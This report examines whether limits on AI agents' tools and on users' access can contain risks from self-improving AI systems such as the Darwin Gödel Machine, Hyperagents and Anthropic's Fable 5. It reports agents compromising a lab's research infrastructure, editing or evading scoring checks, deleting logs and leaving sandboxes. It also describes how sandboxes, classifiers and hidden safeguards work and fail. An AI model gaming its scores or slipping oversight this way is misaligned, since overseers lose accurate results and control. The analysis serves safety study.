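# Whether restricting tool access can contain the risks of self-improving AI

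## Self-improving AI, tool access and what it means to contain a risk

A self-improving AI system changes its own code, its training or its successor in ways that make it better at its tasks, including further self-improvement. The companies that build the most capable AI models now use those models to help build the next ones. They try to reduce the danger by limiting what an AI agent can access while it works, who can use their strongest models and for what purposes. Whether these limits can contain the risk depends partly on people they don't apply to, because a company controls only its own models and others may be able to build self-improving systems without using those models.

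In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) reasoned that a machine able to outdo any person at every intellectual activity would also outdo people at designing machines, and so could design a machine better than itself. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and leave human intelligence far behind. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes this passage.

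Self-improving AI was a thought experiment for decades, but by late 2026 people were trying to measure it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed and falling to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR was more confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's own figures, that the company's agents finish 46%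 of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

The labs, meanwhile, withhold both models and knowledge. In April 2026, Tom's Hardware described Anthropic's Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest known model, as "unreleased". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

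### Three things people call self-improvement

AI companies do not agree on what "self-improving AI" means. Some count any feedback from AI into the making of a better model, while others count only a fully autonomous process, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Under the broader definition, self-improvement is not new. The computer scientist John Thickstun points out in the article that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found the terminology just as inconsistent in the research literature. It adds that "better" always means better according to some evaluator, whether a test suite, a scoring model or a person, so a system can improve itself only as reliably as something can judge the result.

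An AI agent has two parts that self-improvement could change. One is the model, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of trained numbers called weights. The other is the harness, the software around the model that gives it prompts, memory, tools and a loop to act in. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) writes the agent as a pair, (W, C), where W is the weights and C is the code and other material that the model operates.

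An agent can rewrite its harness, which changes C but not the weights, W. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, edits its own code. Since a harness is ordinary text and software, an agent that can edit files can usually edit its harness too. Under the assumptions of *Audit the Scaffold*, once rewriting no longer lets the agent reach new kinds of solution, its gains level off at or below a ceiling, V*(W). This ceiling is the best quality those weights could achieve with any harness the model can construct. The result applies to a mathematical model of such agents, and real ones may stay far below their ceiling for a long time.

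A system can also improve how a model is trained, which changes W or the process that produces it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a small test of this, which the company repeats with every model it releases. Claude, Anthropic's model family, receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The multiple depends on how much slack the starting code contains, so Anthropic warns against taking the 52 as a real-world training speed-up. The comparison between models is more informative. Some research systems change the harness as well as the weights. The method in *SIA* (2026) rewrites the harness first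 and then updates the weights.

People worry most about an AI that designs and trains its own successor without human involvement, where the successor can then do the same, and do it better. This is full recursive self-improvement (RSI), and it does not exist as of late 2026. Anthropic wrote in mid-2026, "We are not there yet", and Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, reached the same conclusion in September.

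Nobody can say with much precision how near self-improving AI is. Anthropic grades its research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, no measured work had reached full autonomy by August 2026, but Claude "led" about 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*). Claude models also did the grading. One studied how staff carried out the sampled tasks, and another assigned the levels.

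People still choose what to work on, and two experiments had different results when agents were given a research question. Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves, though the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. In the other experiment, described by Salvaggio, researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished human papers and had the human researchers grade the work. The agents managed the engineering but failed at nearly everything else. They did not take feedback, and they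 persisted with plainly fruitless approaches.

The results are less contradictory than they look, because the tasks differed. Anthropic's staff had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so its agents had a score to raise, while the agents in the other experiment had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Chen and colleagues report the same pattern across the literature, with self-improvement strongest where a dependable checker exists. In nearly all the work they surveyed, a person still audits the outcome. They also caution that outsiders see only what the leading labs publish, so the most advanced practice is partly hidden.

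There is no agreed point at which ordinary AI-assisted development becomes recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, started a programme on the subject because nobody has settled which signals should trigger closer monitoring.

### Restricting the agent and restricting the user

"Tool access" is also ambiguous. An agent's tools are anything it can act through, such as a web browser, a command line, a store of files, or permission to edit its own code. An agent-side restriction limits these tools, while a user-side restriction limits which people can use a model or which of its capabilities they can use. People in the debate call both "restricting access", and they often draw conclusions about one from arguments about the other.

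A clear example of an agent-side restriction comes from OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company discovered agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On July 20 it temporarily shut down the container service used for training (containers are walled-off environments in which programs run), and it later restored the service with significant additional restrictions. The company's own researchers used the models both before and after, but the agents could reach less. As a result, computing power devoted to reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, fell sharply while teams rearranged their work.

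Mythos Preview was the reverse case in April 2026. The public could not use it, but in Anthropic's speed test the model could rewrite training code, run it, time it and try again. Keeping the public out was a user-side restriction, and it did not limit what the model could do for people who had access.

### From internal use to downloadable weights

A developer usually has options between keeping a system secret and publishing it. Wider release, meaning any step that lets more people use a system, usually follows the stages below, though a developer can skip some or stop at any of them.

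| Stage | Who can use the model | Can the developer monitor use? | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Yes | Yes |
| Selected partners | Outside organisations under contract | Usually, as the contract allows | Yes |
| Public app | Anyone with an account | Yes | Yes |
| Programming interface | Anyone who builds software on the hosted model | Requests and replies, but not what the software does with them | Yes |
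| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | No | No |

The weights usually stay on computers run by the developer or its cloud supplier until the last stage, when people can download them. Before then, each request passes through those computers, so the developer can log it, refuse it, close the account or switch the model off. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can take down the download page and sue over a breach of licence, but it cannot see what the copies do or recall them. Users can also retrain an open-weight model, for instance to stop it refusing requests.

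The developer loses control over the agent's tools one stage earlier. A customer who uses a hosted model through a programming interface can write the harness, and so decide whether the agent gets a network connection or a command line. The developer can still end that customer's access if it notices what the customer is doing.

If someone steals a model's weights, the model moves to the bottom row, whatever its developer intended. Withdrawing a model also does not remove the outputs it has already produced, including answers that somebody else may have saved to train a different model.

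### Containment, delay and marginal risk

In this report, containing a risk means keeping the probability of the harm low for as long as the danger lasts. This is a demanding standard, and a restriction can be worth having without meeting it.

F(t) is the probability that a specified harm has happened by time t. Containment means that F(t) stays below a small tolerated level, ε, throughout the dangerous period. A pure delay of length d replaces F(t) with F(t − d), which moves the curve to the right but doesn't change the height it eventually reaches. A proportional reduction replaces F(t) with r × F(t), where r is below one, which lowers the curve but may leave it well above ε. In an invented example, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 20%, and people would tolerate 1%. A restriction that delays the catastrophe by one year leaves the chance at 20% after eleven years, and a restriction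 that halves the risk leaves it at 10% after ten. Most people would want both restrictions, but neither contains the risk.

Delaying a risk can also help reduce it, because people can use the time to prepare. The newsletter Noahpinion describes "pacing", the deliberate slowing of AI development, as a way to gain time for other precautions, such as better alignment and tighter security around biological laboratories. If those precautions arrive, the later part of the curve drops as well as moving. The value of ε is a judgement about what a society should tolerate and cannot be determined by measurement.

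Marginal risk is a different quantity. It is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with the alternatives open to them:

marginal risk = P(harm if the developer releases) − P(harm if it does not)

Both probabilities depend on what else people can obtain. If an equally capable model is already free to download, the difference may be close to zero even when both probabilities are alarming. If the new model is far ahead of the alternatives, the difference starts large and shrinks as they catch up. The difference also depends on what counts as an alternative, since a rival's hosted model with safeguards is a weaker substitute than a model anyone can run unsupervised.

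So a statement about marginal risk cannot replace one about total risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August 2026 report, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both findings concern total risk, so they do not depend on what other developers offered.

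### Misuse and loss of control

"The harm" in these definitions can be misuse or loss of control. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system, such as an attack on computer networks. Self-improvement makes capable systems better and cheaper, and so more useful to people who want to cause such harm. Loss of control is harm that the system itself causes when it acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it.

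Good saw the second danger. In a passage Scribner quotes, he called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Anthropic suggests that misalignment, meaning behaviour that developers don't intend, is rare in today's models but could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. It also says that well-aligned models might find solutions people have missed. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Scribner also cites critics who see the milestone more as automated coding than as a sign of doom.

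A restriction may work on one of these dangers and fail on the other. Cutting an agent off from the network can keep it from reaching systems its operators never meant it to touch, but it does not stop a criminal who has the weights and can reconnect the network. Limiting who may use a model can deny it to that criminal, but would not have stopped the agents that compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, because they were already inside. In the extreme case, where a lab keeps a model wholly to itself, outsiders cannot misuse it unless they steal it or break in. The lab may still be using it heavily for AI research, which is where any loss of control over successor models would begin. By mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour.

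## Restricting what a self-improving agent can use

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, shows how agent-side restrictions work in practice, because its developers published the code and the precautions they took. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test in which the system changes its own code and then measures whether the change helped.

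### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

A run starts with one coding agent. In the main experiment, this was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, in a short Python harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting entire files. The agent becomes the first entry in an archive, and the system starts each cycle by picking a parent from that archive.

The choice is partly random. It favours agents with high scores and agents that have few children so far. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, describe a successor with a very similar rule and write it as a weight for each agent:

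w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the agent's score, m is the average score of the three best agents, and n is the number of working children the agent has produced. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose m is 0.45. An agent that scores 0.50 and has four children gets a weight of about 0.12, while one that scores 0.40 and has none gets about 0.38, so the weaker agent is about three times as likely to become a parent. Favoring agents with fewer children keeps the search from repeatedly building on one early success.

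A model then reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent attempted, picks one general weakness, and writes a bug report describing how to fix it. The parent handles the report like any other programming task, except that it edits a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. One small edit, among the most productive in the main run, replaced the command that overwrote a whole file with one that swaps an exact passage of text for another. Other edits made the agent attempt a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt.

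The system tests the child on ten coding tasks to see whether it can still edit code. A child that passes gets 50 more, and the strongest get 200 in total. A child's score is the share of tasks it solves. The system archives every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores poorly, because a weak agent can have strong descendants. The ancestry of the best agent in the main run includes two drops in performance.

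Over 80 cycles, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Editing an agent is also programming, so an agent that gets better at fixing bugs should get better at editing agents too. The researchers checked this by having the original agent do all the editing in one run. The gains in that run tapered off quickly, which suggests that the evolved agents had become better at improving agents.

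The model's weights never changed, so only C changed in the pair (W, C) described earlier. The agents also could not alter the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. But the evolved harness also worked with a different model. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best evolved agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, against 19.0% for the starting agent. Anyone who obtains an evolved harness can therefore give it a stronger model later.

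### What the 2026 systems changed

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people had written the step that turns a log into a bug report, and the agents could not edit it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made this step editable too, in a system they call a hyperagent. Its codebase contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. This let the system improve at jobs unrelated to programming, such as predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper. The agents also built a memory of past attempts and a record of which changes had helped, without being told to.

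To test whether the meta agents had learned something general, the researchers froze some that had evolved on paper review and robotics and had them produce graders for olympiad mathematics. Within 50 attempts, the evolved meta agents typically raised the graders' accuracy from 0 to 62%, while the original meta agent typically left it at 0. The starting score exaggerates the gain, because the first grader failed by not answering in the required format. Progress also levelled off within a few hundred cycles, and the researchers do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

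*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed what an agent looks at before it edits itself. A single failure may be bad luck or may come from any of several faults, so the method lets an agent compare its attempts at two different tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another lineage. If one fault caused two failures, it must lie among the things that both tasks depend on, which leaves fewer possible causes than either failure alone. The method raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot without changing its weights. The same harness reached 96.9% with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Qwen's starting score was well above the Darwin Gödel Machine's final score of 30.7% in 2025, so gains from better models are adding to gains from better harnesses.

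*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a self-improving system built by one independent researcher with a laptop and a cloud account. It reports four results beyond the published record in quantum information, from six days of runs on fourteen problems that cost about $180 in model use. The agent can propose edits to the system's "genome", which holds prompts, tools and notes, but it cannot write to the kernel, which tests each edit. The kernel rejects an edit that touches the kernel's files, lowers performance by more than a noise margin, or makes the system cost more than 1.5 times as much to run. It holds any edit with a suspiciously large gain for a person to review.

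This gate had tested only one of the system's edits to itself when Ganesan published. The edit raised the score on one set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 but doubled the cost, so the kernel rejected it. All the discoveries came from the harness as Ganesan had built it, and Ganesan writes that there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems.

### What the agents cannot reach

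All four systems run their agents in sandboxes, environments that cut a program off from the rest of the computer. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a Google paper comparing such systems, reports this for the Mendel Gödel Machine. The developers of the other three describe their limits in more detail.

| Withheld | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | Infinity Machine |
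|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Limited access | No general access, but a mirror of common software packages | Off by default, on for agents that choose and audit problems |
| Host files | Agents cannot modify the host computer | Agents work in a restricted workspace | System files are read-only, and passwords and keys stay outside |
| Hidden tests | Agents do not see the official tests while solving a task | Agents never see the final test tasks | Agents never see the private data |
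| Scoring code | Hidden from agents in one experiment | Agents cannot edit it | Agents cannot read or edit it |
| Budget | Limits on time and resources | Limits on time, memory and computing power | $4 per run by default, and a cap on each session |

Limiting an agent's network access helps keep it from damaging or misusing other people's systems and from looking up the answers to its own test. Shah and Kathrotia describe coding agents that routinely searched a project's revision history for the human programmer's fix instead of working one out, and advise removing both that history and network access. Limiting access to the host machine's files protects the operator's machine, passwords and other work from a faulty or destructive command. Hidden tests guard against memorisation, because a search with access to every test can produce a program that is just a table of expected answers, which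 passes all the tests but fails on anything new.

If an agent can edit its scoring code, rewriting the test is often easier than solving the task. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits in which self-improving agents weakened tests or edited the scoring scripts, and others in which commercial coding agents could delete logs of their own actions. They add a rule that a modified agent must never be able to grant itself wider permissions than its parent had. Budget limits address runaway spending. Ganesan introduced the cap on each run after one agent worked for 40 minutes, cost $7.15 and pushed a $10 session to $13.88.

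### Gaming the score from inside the sandbox

A sandbox controls what an agent can access, but it doesn't stop the agent from exploiting a badly designed score. The agents in The Infinity Machine did this four times without leaving their sandboxes.

In one task, an agent had to find the smallest neural network that could add two ten-digit numbers. In two and a half minutes, it reduced the official count to one parameter by moving four of the network's numbers from the parameter list into the surrounding code as constants, but the network still had five parameters. In a search for a quantum error-correcting code, the scoring formula gave partial credit for near misses, so an unconfirmed larger code outscored a confirmed smaller one.

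The other two cases came from a search for planets in telescope data, where a planet shows up as a slight dip in a star's brightness. Agents first submitted dips of 500% to 1,200%, although a star cannot lose more than 100% of its light. After Ganesan tightened the rules, an agent noticed that they set no cap on the number of signals that appeared only once or twice, and submitted 279 of them.

Ganesan saw no attempts to escape a sandbox or read hidden data, but did not check the logs systematically for them. The gaming still distorted the results. In the main campaigns, 39 runs beat their starting solution, but eight of those owed some or all of their gain to a flawed scorer that Ganesan later had to fix.

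Hiding the scoring code from an agent makes it less likely to game its score but doesn't prevent it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had the Darwin Gödel Machine try to stop its model from inventing the output of tools it had not used. A hidden function checked for this behaviour using special markers in the log. One agent earned a perfect score after two edits by removing the markers, against instructions, so the function could no longer detect invented output. Agents gamed the score more often when they could read the function.

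Ganesan had more success with better measurement, which involved judging results on data no agent had seen and testing whether each scorer could tell known good answers from bad ones. Even so, an agent that wrote the score for one later run got its direction backwards, and none of the automated checks detected the error. A bad score does more harm in a self-improving system than in a single task because it determines which agents later ones are built from. Sandboxes can also fail, and agents have left test environments that were meant to contain them.

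### The same agent on someone else's computer

Whoever runs the system chooses every limit in the table. Ganesan calls the Infinity Machine's kernel "immutable" in the sense that the agent cannot change it, but Ganesan changed it repeatedly, for instance to fix faults and to add new search strategies by hand. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also loosened one of their own limits, without needing anyone's permission, in a side experiment that let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The agents' rules did not beat the handwritten one.

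The Darwin Gödel Machine is a good test of restricting access because the same agent can run under very different conditions. Its developers ran it in sandboxes with time limits and little network access, monitored the changes it made to its code, and did not use the evolved agents in real software projects. They also released the code. A user enters keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, sets up Docker, a program for running containers, and starts the loop with one command. The developers warn in the repository that the system executes untrusted, model-written code that may behave destructively, and that users accept this risk. The warning for Hyperagents, as reproduced on the software documentation site Mintlify, has the same wording.

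Someone outside the development team who keeps the agent's default settings gets much the same protection as the developers had. If they instead run it outside a container, with full network access and access to real files, a mistake or a malicious instruction can affect more, even though the model, the improvement loop and the agent's capabilities are unchanged. The developers' sandbox is still intact, but it restricts only their own copy.

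Some restraints outside the harness still apply to an outsider who runs the agent. The companies that supply the model can close the user's account, but the user can get around this by switching to a model that runs on their own hardware. The *Quick start* guide to the HyperAgents software package includes such a model among its examples and lists Docker as optional. According to Mintlify, the licence for Hyperagents also prohibits commercial use, but the owner can enforce it only after discovering a breach.

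Default settings offer some protection, because most people who download research code mean no harm and many will never change the defaults. Users also have their own reasons to keep some of the limits. A sandbox protects the user's computer, a spending cap protects their money, and hidden tests keep the loop from producing agents that only look better. Someone who wants a capable agent will probably keep all three, whatever their purpose. They have the least reason to keep the limits that protect other people, especially the network restriction, because an agent cannot act on outside systems without a connection. Default settings therefore probably prevent many accidents but do little to stop deliberate misuse, and they have no effect on someone who rebuilds a published method from its description.

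Developers could also build limits into the agent itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest giving a self-improving system a part that it cannot modify, which could evaluate and halt the rest. This part might well constrain the agent, but a person with the source code could delete it.

### What the limits cost

An agent with fewer tools can do less, which gives the people who run it a reason to loosen the limits. In one run of the Infinity Machine, an agent chose a mathematical problem and gave the best known result as 215. A second agent, which had network access to audit the choice, found that people had already published solutions of up to 223. Without that access, Ganesan notes, the system would have rediscovered a public result and reported it as a new record. Resource limits also caused problems. A 2 GB memory limit killed the evaluation of a valid solution, and a spending limit on the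 cloud account stopped four attempts to train a language model before they produced a valid result. The restrictions that OpenAI placed on its agents in July 2026 caused similar problems on a much larger scale.

Some limits don't reduce an agent's ability much. Shah and Kathrotia let a harness evolve on bug-fixing tasks in two ways. In the first, a model rewrote the whole harness at once with no checks, and the result solved 17 of 40 new tasks. In the second, each edit could change only one module and had to pass a validation test and stay under a cap on running costs. That version solved 16 of 40 while processing about a tenth as much text per task, although the search for it took four times as many trial runs. When the researchers attached both harnesses to a stronger model, the restricted one solved 15 tasks and the unrestricted one solved 12. The samples are small, but checking the edits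 does not seem to have reduced ability much. However, the experiment tested limits on which edits survive, so it doesn't show how much ability an agent loses without access to the network or its files.

Researchers also have scientific reasons to loosen the limits. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept their agents from changing the scoring and the choice of parents, partly for safety, but they list this as one of the system's limitations. As future work, they propose letting such systems modify more of themselves, including the environment they run in, where a sandbox's restrictions are enforced. They also warn that their safeguards may become "increasingly strained or infeasible" as self-improving systems grow more capable, because the systems could change faster than people can audit them. They logged every prompt, edit and test result in their experiments, but logging is a safeguard only as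 long as people can keep up with reading the logs.

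## Restricting what users can get from a model

A company that hosts its own model can refuse a request no matter what harness or tools the customer has attached. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that limit the model's help on several subjects, including building advanced AI models. Fable 5 is therefore a direct test of user-side restrictions on self-improvement.

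### One model with two names

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published at the launch on June 9, explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that defend critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Everyone else could use Fable 5. In April the company had withheld models of this class because they were so good at finding software vulnerabilities. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that by June the company was confident its new safeguards would stop malicious users from using those skills.

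The safeguards rely heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for blocked subjects. Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs) and the acceleration of frontier AI development.

### Blocking help with AI development

The classifiers for AI development screen for work on frontier large language models, the most advanced models of Claude's kind. The system card gives three examples: pretraining pipelines, which feed a new model vast amounts of text in the first stage of its training; distributed training infrastructure, which splits that training across many chips; and accelerator design, which is the design of the chips themselves. All three concern the production of the weights, W, rather than the harness, C. Anthropic expected the classifiers not to affect the vast majority of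 AI research.

When one of these classifiers triggers in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice. When one triggers on a request sent through the programming interface, the interface blocks the request by default and returns a reason. The customer's software can then retry or send the request to another model. Customers can also choose to have Anthropic send blocked requests to Opus automatically.

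A blocked user therefore loses only the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Fable 5 scored 53.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 45.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge. These scores are only a rough guide, since the gap in AI research may be larger or smaller.

Anthropic's stated reason was a concern about "accelerating other AI developers" whose systems might pose risks like those of its own systems but lack matching safeguards. It said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a classifier also affects people who don't intend to follow the terms, whom a contract does little to restrain.

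The same document reports that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, and that the company had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling of its rate of progress. These findings are compatible with the restriction, because a model can help a competitor considerably without doing either. But they mean Anthropic was guarding against a moderate speed-up, not a model it believed could build its own successor.

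### The hidden version

At launch, the safeguards for AI development were invisible. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduces the original text of the system card. Fable 5 would still answer a flagged request, but Anthropic would make the answer worse without telling the user. The card named three possible methods:

- changing the prompt before the model receives it
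- adding "steering vectors", sets of numbers that shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction
- applying a small amount of extra training that alters the model's behaviour

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The launch announcement listed the visible safeguards but not this one. Readers found it on page 13 of a 319-page document, and it drew fierce criticism. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "secret sabotage", and former Anthropic employees also objected. By the end of June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. It revised the system card on June 11. Anthropic kept the restriction, but flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8.

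In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic explained why it originally made the safeguard invisible. People can probe a visible safeguard, because they learn from each refusal that they need to try something else, so it has to be robust, and that takes time to build. An invisible safeguard reveals less and can target requests more narrowly, with fewer false alarms. The company therefore warned that the visible version might wrongly flag more requests at first.

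The visible version is still better for most users. Those who know that a classifier has triggered can report a mistake or use another model, rather than risk unknowingly building on a deliberately weakened answer. Secrecy would also have made it hard for outsiders to notice if Anthropic later widened the restriction.

### Research, false alarms and motive

Researchers outside the big labs stood to lose the most. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that other critics worried academics couldn't test the model properly or use it for AI research in the public interest. Safety research is a particular problem because much of it involves training and modifying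 models, and a classifier may not be able to distinguish it from work on a rival product.

Making the safeguard visible answers part of this objection, because researchers can now tell which model produced an answer. Anthropic's narrow target answers another part, at least in theory, since a team training a small model to recognise tumours doesn't need to design a chip or a pretraining pipeline. Neither reply helps people who study large-scale training or who build open models as Lambert does, because the classifiers target that work.

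The estimate of 0.03% of traffic is also a poor measure of the effect on these groups. If the affected organisations were 0.1% of all organisations and used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, 0.03% of all traffic would be 30% of theirs. If they used it more than average, the share would be smaller but could still include the work they cared about most.

False alarms are hard to avoid when a classifier is meant to detect something rare. If 100 out of a million requests concerned frontier AI development, a classifier that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would flag 99 requests correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. About 91% of the flagged requests would be false alarms. Making the classifier less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more of the targeted requests through.

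Anthropic accepted many mistaken blocks to be surer of catching dangerous requests. It set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. The biology classifiers were so strict at launch that when Understanding AI's writer asked "What is protein?", Fable 5 passed the question to Opus. Tuning can prevent many of these mistakes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August while still barring work in areas such as virology. A mistaken block also does little harm in the apps, where the user still gets an answer from a capable model.

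Critics also suspected a commercial motive. Anthropic competes with the developers it was refusing to help, and it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch. Lambert thought the measure had more to do with protecting the company's position than with safety, partly because Anthropic had handled it differently from its biology and cybersecurity safeguards. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a company may legitimately refuse to help its rivals build frontier models for competitive reasons, safety reasons or both. But he considered the secrecy a serious mistake.

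This reply supports Anthropic's right to restrict its product but does not address whether the restriction makes anyone safer. The design only loosely fits Anthropic's stated concern about developers without adequate safeguards, because the classifiers respond to the subject of a request, regardless of how careful the customer is. A rival with better safeguards than Anthropic's would be blocked too. Exempting developers who pass a safety review would fit the concern more closely, and Anthropic already vets outside users for access to its biology and cybersecurity capabilities. However, Anthropic would then have to judge its competitors, which would be awkward.

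### Howard's alternative

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could use the top model for frontier AI research while hindering anyone else who tried, so the frontier would advance and the imbalance of power would grow. In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced, Howard proposed instead that the lab with the top-ranked model must not use it for frontier AI work, and that everyone else should have access to it. HeMeant this as a challenge to companies that say they want a slowdown. Howard himself doesn't want to slow self-improvement and would rather spread it as widely as possible.

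Howard argued that the proposed rule would stop the frontier from advancing "by definition", but that would follow only if no lab except the leading one could advance it. Under the rule, the leading lab's rivals would have the best available research tool and a strong incentive to use it.

In an invented example, two labs are trying to build a model better than today's best. Without AI help, the leader would need 12 months and the runner-up 16. The top model doubles a lab's speed, and the next-best models, which both labs have, multiply it by 1.5.

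| Who may use the top model for AI research | Leader finishes after | Runner-up finishes after | Frontier advances after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs | 6 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| Only the leader (Anthropic's policy) | 6 months | 10.7 months | 6 months |
| Only the runner-up (Howard's rule) | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Neither lab | 8 months | 10.7 months | 8 months |

Howard is right about the main comparison. Restricting only the runner-up leaves the frontier advancing at the same speed and widens the leader's advantage. Howard's rule delays the next advance by two months and removes that advantage. But it doesn't stop progress, and the delay depends on how far behind the runner-up is. If the runner-up needed 13 months instead of 16, it would finish after 6.5 months with the top model's help, and the rule would delay the next advance by only two weeks. The runner-up would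 then become the leader and have to give its new model to everyone else, including the lab it had just overtaken, so the labs could take turns advancing the frontier indefinitely.

The rule would also be difficult to apply. Somebody would have to decide which model ranks first, but one model may be best at mathematics and another at programming. A lab could avoid first place by keeping its best model secret, so the rule would reward hidden development, which outsiders find hardest to check. Enforcement would have to happen inside the lab, where engineers use the same model for ordinary programming and for frontier research. A lab that agreed to the rule could also continue its research with its second-best model.

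Wider access would also bring risks. Under Howard's rule, labs could keep their safeguards against biological and cyber misuse, but they could no longer deny research help to a developer that takes few precautions, an outcome Anthropic said it wanted to avoid. In the example, Anthropic's policy delays the runner-up by 2.7 months, which has some value if the runner-up is reckless and the leader is not. Howard's rule makes more sense to someone who distrusts the leader as much as its rivals, or who fears a single dominant lab more than a close race.

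Stopping both labs from using the top model would slow both the frontier and the runner-up. Both labs would have to accept the limit, and there would need to be a way to check that they were keeping to it.

### The order of June 12

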